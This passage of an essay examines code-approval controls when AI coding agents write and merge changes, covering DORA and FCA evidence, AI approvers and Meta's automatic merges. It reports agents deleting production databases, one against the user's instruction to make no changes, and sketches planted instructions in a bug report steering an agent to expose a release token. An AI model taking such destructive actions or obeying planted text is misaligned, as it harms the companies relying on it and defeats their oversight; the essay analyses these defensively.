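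Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway let a single request delete a storage volume without confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through its API was immediate and permanent. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window did not apply.

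Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. The delay is a compensating control because it gives a colleague two days to notice a deletion that nobody approved beforehand. A deletion on Friday evening would still become final on Sunday evening, when many small companies have nobody at work.

TechTarget also mentions Replit's coding agent, which deleted an early user's production database in July 2025 even though the user had told it to make no changes.

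Outsiders can also obtain release credentials. In 2025, someone planted malicious instructions for an AI agent in Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, a code editor. TechTarget reports that AWS traced the problem to "an inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the project's build configuration.

Even an agent with few permissions can give an attacker a route to a release token. Suppose an agent only sorts bug reports but runs on the same build system as the release job. Text planted in a report could lead the agent to alter a file that the release job later uses, and the altered file could expose a token that the agent never had. To prevent this, the company should run releases on a separate system that shares no files with jobs that read outsiders' text.

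The table gives the likely effect of each kind of control, and for Cost Explorer it assumes that the Financial Times' account is right:

| Case | Narrower permissions alone | Approval by a second party |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | Enough, if the role could not delete the environment | Probably enough, if the approver saw the deletion command |
| PocketOS | Enough, if the token worked only in staging | Probably enough for the deletion, but code review would not have seen it |
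| Replit | Enough, if the agent could reach only a test database | Probably enough, if the platform enforced it |
| Amazon Q extension | Probably enough, if the token could not change the released code | Enough only if the token could not bypass approval and the reviewer noticed the instructions |

Narrower permissions might have prevented all four incidents, and unlike approval, they don't make anyone wait for a colleague. But someone has to be able to deploy the refund code, and occasionally to delete an old database. Whoever can do these things properly can also do them by mistake or for gain, so the company still needs a second party for those few people and agents. PocketOS also shows why an account that can delete the live data should not be able to delete the backups, a separation that delays no one.

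Case reports can't show how much any of these controls reduces harm. Nobody knows how many agents used production credentials that month without incident, or how many engineers deleted databases by hand. Deletions by AI agents probably get more press than deletions by engineers, and an attempt that a second person stopped rarely becomes news. The sources also have their own interests, since Amazon sells Kiro and Crane had reason to blame his suppliers.

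### Does approval before release reduce failures?

After an outage, companies often start requiring approval from someone outside the team. The best-known evidence against this practice comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme now owned by Google and unrelated to the EU law of the same name.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* draws on a survey that asked almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, whether significant changes needed approval from an external body, such as a change advisory board, or from a senior manager. DORA sorted respondents into four performance groups by how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach production, how fast they recovered from incidents, and what share of their changes failed. Respondents who needed such approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. Those with a clear approval process were 1.8 times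 more likely to be in the highest.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because DORA defines the groups partly by speed. A board that meets once a month pushes a team towards the lowest group just by making it wait. The change failure rate is a better test, and DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) also found no correlation between external approval and failure rates, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. One sentence in the 2019 report describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures, but this is probably a mistake because it contradicts both the report's next paragraph and the book.

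DORA's explanation is that approvals cause queues, queues lead to larger and less frequent releases, and larger releases fail more often. Its data supported this. If agents merge 40 changes every working day and a board meets every two weeks, each release contains 400 changes, any of which could be the cause if invoices break afterwards.

The survey cannot establish that boards are the cause. Respondents described their own organisations at a single point in time, and a company with fragile systems may have set up a board because its releases kept failing. DORA also found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which it attributes partly to tightly connected systems and partly to heavy processes. Change failure rates, like defect counts, are a poor guide to misuse.

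The result also predates coding agents. DORA still cites the 2019 survey in its guidance on change approval, and its *Core Model* lists streamlined approval among the practices that predict good performance. Faster code production could lengthen the queues, but it could also leave peer reviewers less time for each change.

The FCA used operational records as well as questionnaires. It analysed more than a million production changes made in 2019, using figures from 23 financial firms. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for changes in general.

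Neither figure proves that the boards were useless, because firms send them the most difficult changes and engineers may repair or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. Still, a firm whose board never rejects anything needs other evidence that the board prevents harm. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures, which fits DORA's explanation. But firms that did more of their work by DevOps methods, which bring development and operations together, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA considered the sample too small to draw a conclusion from that difference.

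DORA argues that peer review achieves separation of duties if the platform records who wrote and who approved each change. Automated checks can also block an approved change, for example one that would raise storage costs above a set amount. Advisory boards would still coordinate teams and advise on decisions such as whether to accept more risk to meet a deadline.

By this standard, a senior engineer who reads a teammate's code is a peer reviewer, while a senior manager who signs off other teams' changes is the kind of approver associated with slower delivery. Amazon's reported rule could have led to either kind of review, depending on who the senior engineers were.

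Peer review and an automated deployer can therefore satisfy a two-party rule, as when Ruth instructs the agent, Daniel approves the change and the merge triggers deployment. This holds only if neither Ruth nor Daniel can reach production another way or change the pipeline alone.

DORA also accepts pair programming, in which two people write the code together, as a form of approval. That does not work if Ruth's partner is a coding agent, because she controls the agent.

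This arrangement is hardest to maintain in emergencies. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes in the FCA's data, but almost 20% at some firms. If the normal route takes two days, engineers will want to keep a production credential in reserve, and an agent working on their machines may find it. DORA therefore recommends making the normal route fast enough for emergencies too. A company that can review and release a fix in 15 minutes has much less reason to keep such a credential where an agent can find it.

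## Approval rules that scale with risk, including approval by AI

Even a 15-minute emergency route needs someone to approve the fix, and a company that requires a second person on every change needs that person 40 times a day. Many teams now sort changes by the harm they could do and require more approval for the riskier ones. A correction to a help page might merge after automated checks alone, while a change to the refund code needs Daniel's approval.

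The practitioner's guide *AI Code Review*, from Understanding Data, sets four tiers of approval. The agent merges its own changes to marketing copy. Internal tools need CI and one AI reviewer, shared infrastructure needs several different reviewers, and code that moves money also needs a human owner.

In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) argues that reviewers who skim to keep up with more pull requests will let bugs through, so they should save their attention for changes that alter behaviour or are hard to undo. Engineers at his company, Mergify, which sells merge automation, went from 1.7 pull requests per working day in 2025 to 2.7 in 2026. If a company with 40 changes a day let 58% merge without a person, as Vercel does in its largest repository, 17 would remain. An approver with four hours would then have 14 minutes for each instead of six, though the remaining changes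 would also be the harder ones.

Danjou would automatically merge an update to outside software if it passes CI and a security scan and has a clean list of changes. These checks are reasonable protection against accidents, but an attacker who has taken over the outside project writes the list of changes and can probably get new malicious code past the tests and scans too.

### The Claude Code team's process

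Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a process that leaves most of the reading to machines. A typical change goes through seven steps:

1. Before there is a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the code in a fresh context.
2. The pull request triggers CI, which repeats the tests on every platform. A failure blocks the merge.
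3. AI reviewers look for bugs, and a separate automated review looks for security problems. An open finding from either also blocks the merge.
4. A classifier, a model that sorts changes into categories, decides how many people must approve.
5. A merge queue runs the checks again on the latest main code with the change added. This catches pairs of changes that work separately but not together, such as refund code that calls a function another engineer has just renamed.
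6. The new feature usually starts behind a flag, a switch that turns it on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get it first, then users on the "latest" channel, and finally those on the "stable" channel.
7. The author and an on-call engineer watch for faults. They can turn off the flag, repair the code or revert the change.

@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* gives the tiers for the fourth step:

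| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still require another person's approval when the tier doesn't, and changes to some files always need a person's approval. The second classifier makes the process safer when the first underestimates a risk, unless both misjudge the same change.

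The team wants most pull requests to merge with "at most one human in the loop, who can be the author", without more reverts or incidents. This departs from the four-eyes principle, because the person who asked Claude for the code can be the only person involved. An ordinary product change with a human author and a separate approver involves two people, so the team can reach its goal only if most changes need no approval or the person who instructed Claude can also approve them.

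Wang argues that asking whether a human read the code is an imprecise way of asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. This is persuasive for honest errors, but an automated check is enough to guard against misuse only if the code's author can't change the check or practise getting past it.

Some of the safeguards also suit Claude Code better than they would a billing system. Anthropic's employees can find a fault in a coding tool by using it for a day, but they would be unlikely to find a wrong refund that way, because few of them would cancel a subscription.

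### Products that let AI approve

AI reviewers originally only gave advice. Anthropic's *Code Review* stated, while the product was a research preview, that its findings neither approved nor blocked a pull request. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an internal system that approves clean code and blocks code with serious faults. Up to seven specialised agents review each change, and a coordinator judges their findings.

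Since September, GitHub has also let Copilot's approval count toward the required number if an administrator allows it. Otherwise, Copilot's review only assesses whether the pull request is ready. GitHub says new commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. Copilot's approval can replace Daniel's if the repository requires one approval, but Daniel may still have to approve if it requires two.

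Claude Approvals is part of Claude Ship, which also includes Anthropic's reviewer and PR Steward. Anthropic said it launched Claude Ship in November because, although a person can easily approve every change when people write every line, many developers now build with agents (quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*).

A Claude Approvals policy sets how many people must approve a change, counted as "seats", separately from whether Claude may approve it. Anthropic suggests two people for billing code. But the author can fill one of the seats, so a one-seat policy may not involve anyone else.

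The table applies three policies to the refund code. It assumes that GitHub requires no other approval, or that Claude's approval satisfies GitHub's rule:

| Seats for billing code | Ruth's account opens the pull request | A bot's account opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Ruth and one other person | Two people |
| One | Nobody except Ruth | One person, possibly Ruth |
| Zero | Nobody except Ruth | Nobody |

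Only requiring two approvals preserves the four-eyes principle here, and the company must still make sure that the two people who approve a bot's change can judge it independently. If Ruth instructed the bot, she and Daniel are the two decision-makers. A company can also require approval from a person who isn't an author of the change, which makes the intention clearer than a required number of approvals does.

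In the "nobody except Ruth" cases, Ruth may not have read the code either. The /ship command lets developers have Claude commit their pending work, open the pull request under their name, review it and fix the problems it considers valid. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), Claude then watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks and comments. The command won't commit changes to files that set rules, such as CLAUDE.md, so the developer has to commit those by hand. This is a useful restriction on the agent, but it doesn't ensure that a second person reads the rules.

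The most extreme case the zero-seat policy allows is a merge that no person has approved. Suppose the company's bot notices complaints about refunds, writes a code change and opens a pull request. The policy lets Claude approve it, GitHub counts that approval, and the repository merges approved changes automatically. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) confirms that a change can reach the main code this way without a person touching it. If the merge also triggers deployment, customers will use the new refund code before anyone at the company has reviewed it.

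A rule that lets Claude approve changes does not start a code review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor an AI has reviewed. The company can prevent this by allowing Claude to approve only when Code Review passes. Anthropic recommends starting the policy in observe mode, which shows what the outcome would have been under the policy but normally doesn't block merges. It is easy to leave the policy in that mode by mistake. Anthropic also warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

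A policy can also set approvals using a classifier's output or facts such as the number of lines changed, but neither is a good way to exempt billing code from human review. Code that diverts refunds for expired cards can be one short line, and a misleading comment beside it could cause the classifier to label it harmless. Classifiers also make mistakes when no one is trying to deceive them. A company that merges 40 changes each working day merges about 10,000 a year. If 500 of them affect money and the classifier recognises 95% of those, 25 will merge without the intended approval. Requiring human review for every change to the billing folder avoids most of these errors, so it is safer to use classifiers only to add approvals.

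### Fewer reverts per change

The Claude Code team's main evidence is that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026 while the share the team reverted fell by over 40%. This makes it unlikely that the process let through a large amount of obviously broken code. The figures are weaker evidence that the code became safer.

Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. In September it merges 1,000 similar ones and again reverts 50, but it also merges 1,000 small corrections to wording and documentation made by agents, and reverts ten of those. The revert rate falls to 3%, although the ordinary changes are no better and the number of reverts has risen from 50 to 60. These invented counts show how a doubling in volume and a 40% fall in the revert rate could come entirely from a different mix of work.

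The team was also improving other parts of the review process, which could have reduced reverts even if the number of human approvals had stayed the same. It collected pull requests that had caused incidents or needed reverting, had engineers confirm the bugs, and now tests its AI reviewer on them every day. It also changed the rules for repeat reviews after one pull request went through more than 50 rounds in a night. About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round. After the change, the share of internal pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%, according to @IT.

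Counting reverts also misses several kinds of harm. Engineers who turn off a faulty feature's flag may never revert the change, so wider use of flags could lower the revert rate without reducing the number of faults. Wang posted the figures on 15 October, when changes from late September had been in use for only a few weeks. Unless the team counted reverts over the same length of time for June's changes, the comparison would miss some later reverts of the September changes.

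The February fault would probably have gone undetected too. In July, code that divides by 30 pays a customer who cancels after one day 97 cents too much. Few customers would complain about that, and the underpayments wouldn't begin until February.

A revert rate also gives every revert the same weight. On 16 April, before the reported improvement, Anthropic released an instruction in Claude Code that limited the length of Claude's answers. According to the vendor Tenki, the instruction reduced coding quality and Anthropic removed it four days later. That removal counts the same as a colleague restoring a faulty help page after five minutes. The team also watches incident rates, which are better for telling serious failures from minor ones.

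### Meta's automatic merges

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR, Meta's system for reviewing and merging low-risk changes, had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Meta built RADAR because its developers were producing 51% more changes per month than a year earlier, and human reviewers were falling behind.

For code from AI tools, RADAR first excludes fixed categories from automatic approval, including code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The refund code might therefore need review by a person, however safe it looked. A statistical model then estimates the chance that the change will cause an incident. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the change and must be at least eight out of ten confident that every part is safe. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Approved changes then wait for a set time, during which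 a person can still reject them.

Some AI tools follow standard instructions for one type of task, such as removing unused code. Meta lets changes from such a task merge automatically only if the task's earlier changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and people seldom rejected or reverted them. It also limits how many changes each task can merge in a day. By default, only the safest 5% of code by human authors can merge before a person reviews it. If that code also passes a stricter test, nobody has to review it.

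Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Most of this gap could come from how changes are sorted by risk before review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10,000 changes cause 100 incidents. The 1,000 flagged changes cause 60 (6%), and the other 9,000 cause 40 (0.44%). The flagged changes therefore cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the others, before anyone decides how to review either group. RADAR's other filters would widen the gap.

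The example also shows a weakness of risk scores: 40 of the 100 incidents come from changes that the model did not flag. Human review might have prevented some of those incidents. Meta's experts examined the incidents that followed RADAR's reviews and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none. This finding is more relevant than the revert rate, but it depends on experts judging afterwards what a colleague would have noticed.

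During the rollout, Meta expanded the pool of changes that could qualify by risk score from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but they don't give separate rates for before and after the expansion, only combined results. They also acknowledge that other parts of the system were changing and that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

Random assignment would be a fair test, and a company could run a small version. If 23 changes a day qualify to merge without human review, it could randomly pick one of them for human review anyway. After a year it would have about 250 reviews showing what people find in supposedly safe code. Developers would also know that a person might review any change.

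### Why low rates of misuse would not show

We can learn little from these results about dishonest developers, because they are rare and try to avoid the complaints that lead to a revert. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Even if Meta had found no theft in its 331,720 automatic merges, the true rate could still be about one in 110,000. At that rate, a company that merges 10,000 changes a year would expect a theft about once every 11 years, and one theft through billing code could cost the company more than it had saved on review time. The calculation also assumes that Meta would discover every theft.

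A company has to base its decision to keep a second person on billing code on what one dishonest person could do, because the incident record is too weak a guide. The same reasoning supports fewer approvals for a help page that cannot run code or instruct an agent, since an insider gains almost nothing by changing it. Rules based on risk make sense if the company judges risk by the access a change gives an attacker as well as by the chance that it breaks something.

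### One engineer in place of four

A company can also lose its second reviewer by shrinking the team. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, where one senior engineer worked with four AI agents on a digital signature service. The bank had planned the project for four people over about 18 weeks. The engineer finished in nine weeks, at less than 15% of the original cost, including the AI tools.

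The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-generated code at the first review without structural changes. All 113 integration tests passed, but the agents had written them, and the bank's pipeline required them to pass before it released a feature. Checks before release found one defect, an accessibility problem, and no others were found afterwards.

An accessibility specialist signed off each feature, and a human reviewer tested it before approving the production deployment, so the engineer did not control every step, despite the title. The project therefore better supports combining the roles of requester, developer and code reviewer than letting one person release software alone. Acceptance tests would catch a signature page that does not load, but might miss a hidden line of code that copies signed documents to another server.

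It is also a single project, and the engineer took part in the research. The paper's productivity figures are inconsistent because it gives 2.2 as both the points of work completed per hour and the hours needed per point. The shorter schedule and low defect count are easier to interpret, but another team of four never built the same service for comparison.

Vilas Boas and colleagues do not recommend the arrangement as a general model, because if the engineer leaves, nobody else understands the whole product. They prefer two engineers who review how each other directs the agents, with a product specialist available part-time. They expect independent review to remain necessary where a failure could do widespread damage. Two engineers would still cost much less than four and would restore a second decision-maker, but the bank has not tested this version.

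### Shared knowledge and the missing circuit breaker

Review also teaches engineers what their colleagues are building. The Claude Code team accepts that nobody on the team understands the whole codebase, and members ask Claude to explain the parts they need to understand. This is quick, but an engineer who has never read the code will find it harder to notice a mistake in the explanation. The publisher O'Reilly recounts how one team member's Claude fixed a problem that a colleague, Cat, had not got round to. Cat learned of the fix only when her own Claude noticed that it had already landed. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable at Meta for now, because RADAR handles unusually simple changes, but warn that it could stop being acceptable as RADAR takes on more.

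InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a circuit breaker that the Claude Code team does not yet have, which would require more approvals when reverts or incidents rise. The team's engineers want it in place before they let more changes merge without human involvement. For now, people have to watch the figures and tighten the rules themselves. Meta can already pause automation for a type of task that causes an incident.

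A smaller company with 23 automatic merges a day, or 115 in a working week, could build a simple breaker. If it normally reverts 1% of merges, it could require human approval again whenever it reverts four or more in a week. At that 1% rate, chance alone would trip the breaker about once every eight months. If the true revert rate rose to 4%, the breaker would trip in about two weeks out of three. Whoever runs the agents should not be able to reset the breaker alone.

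The breaker would respond only to faults somebody had noticed, so it could not replace a second person checking the refund code. If a thief's change reached production and nobody complained, the revert rate would stay low and the company would keep merging similar changes automatically.
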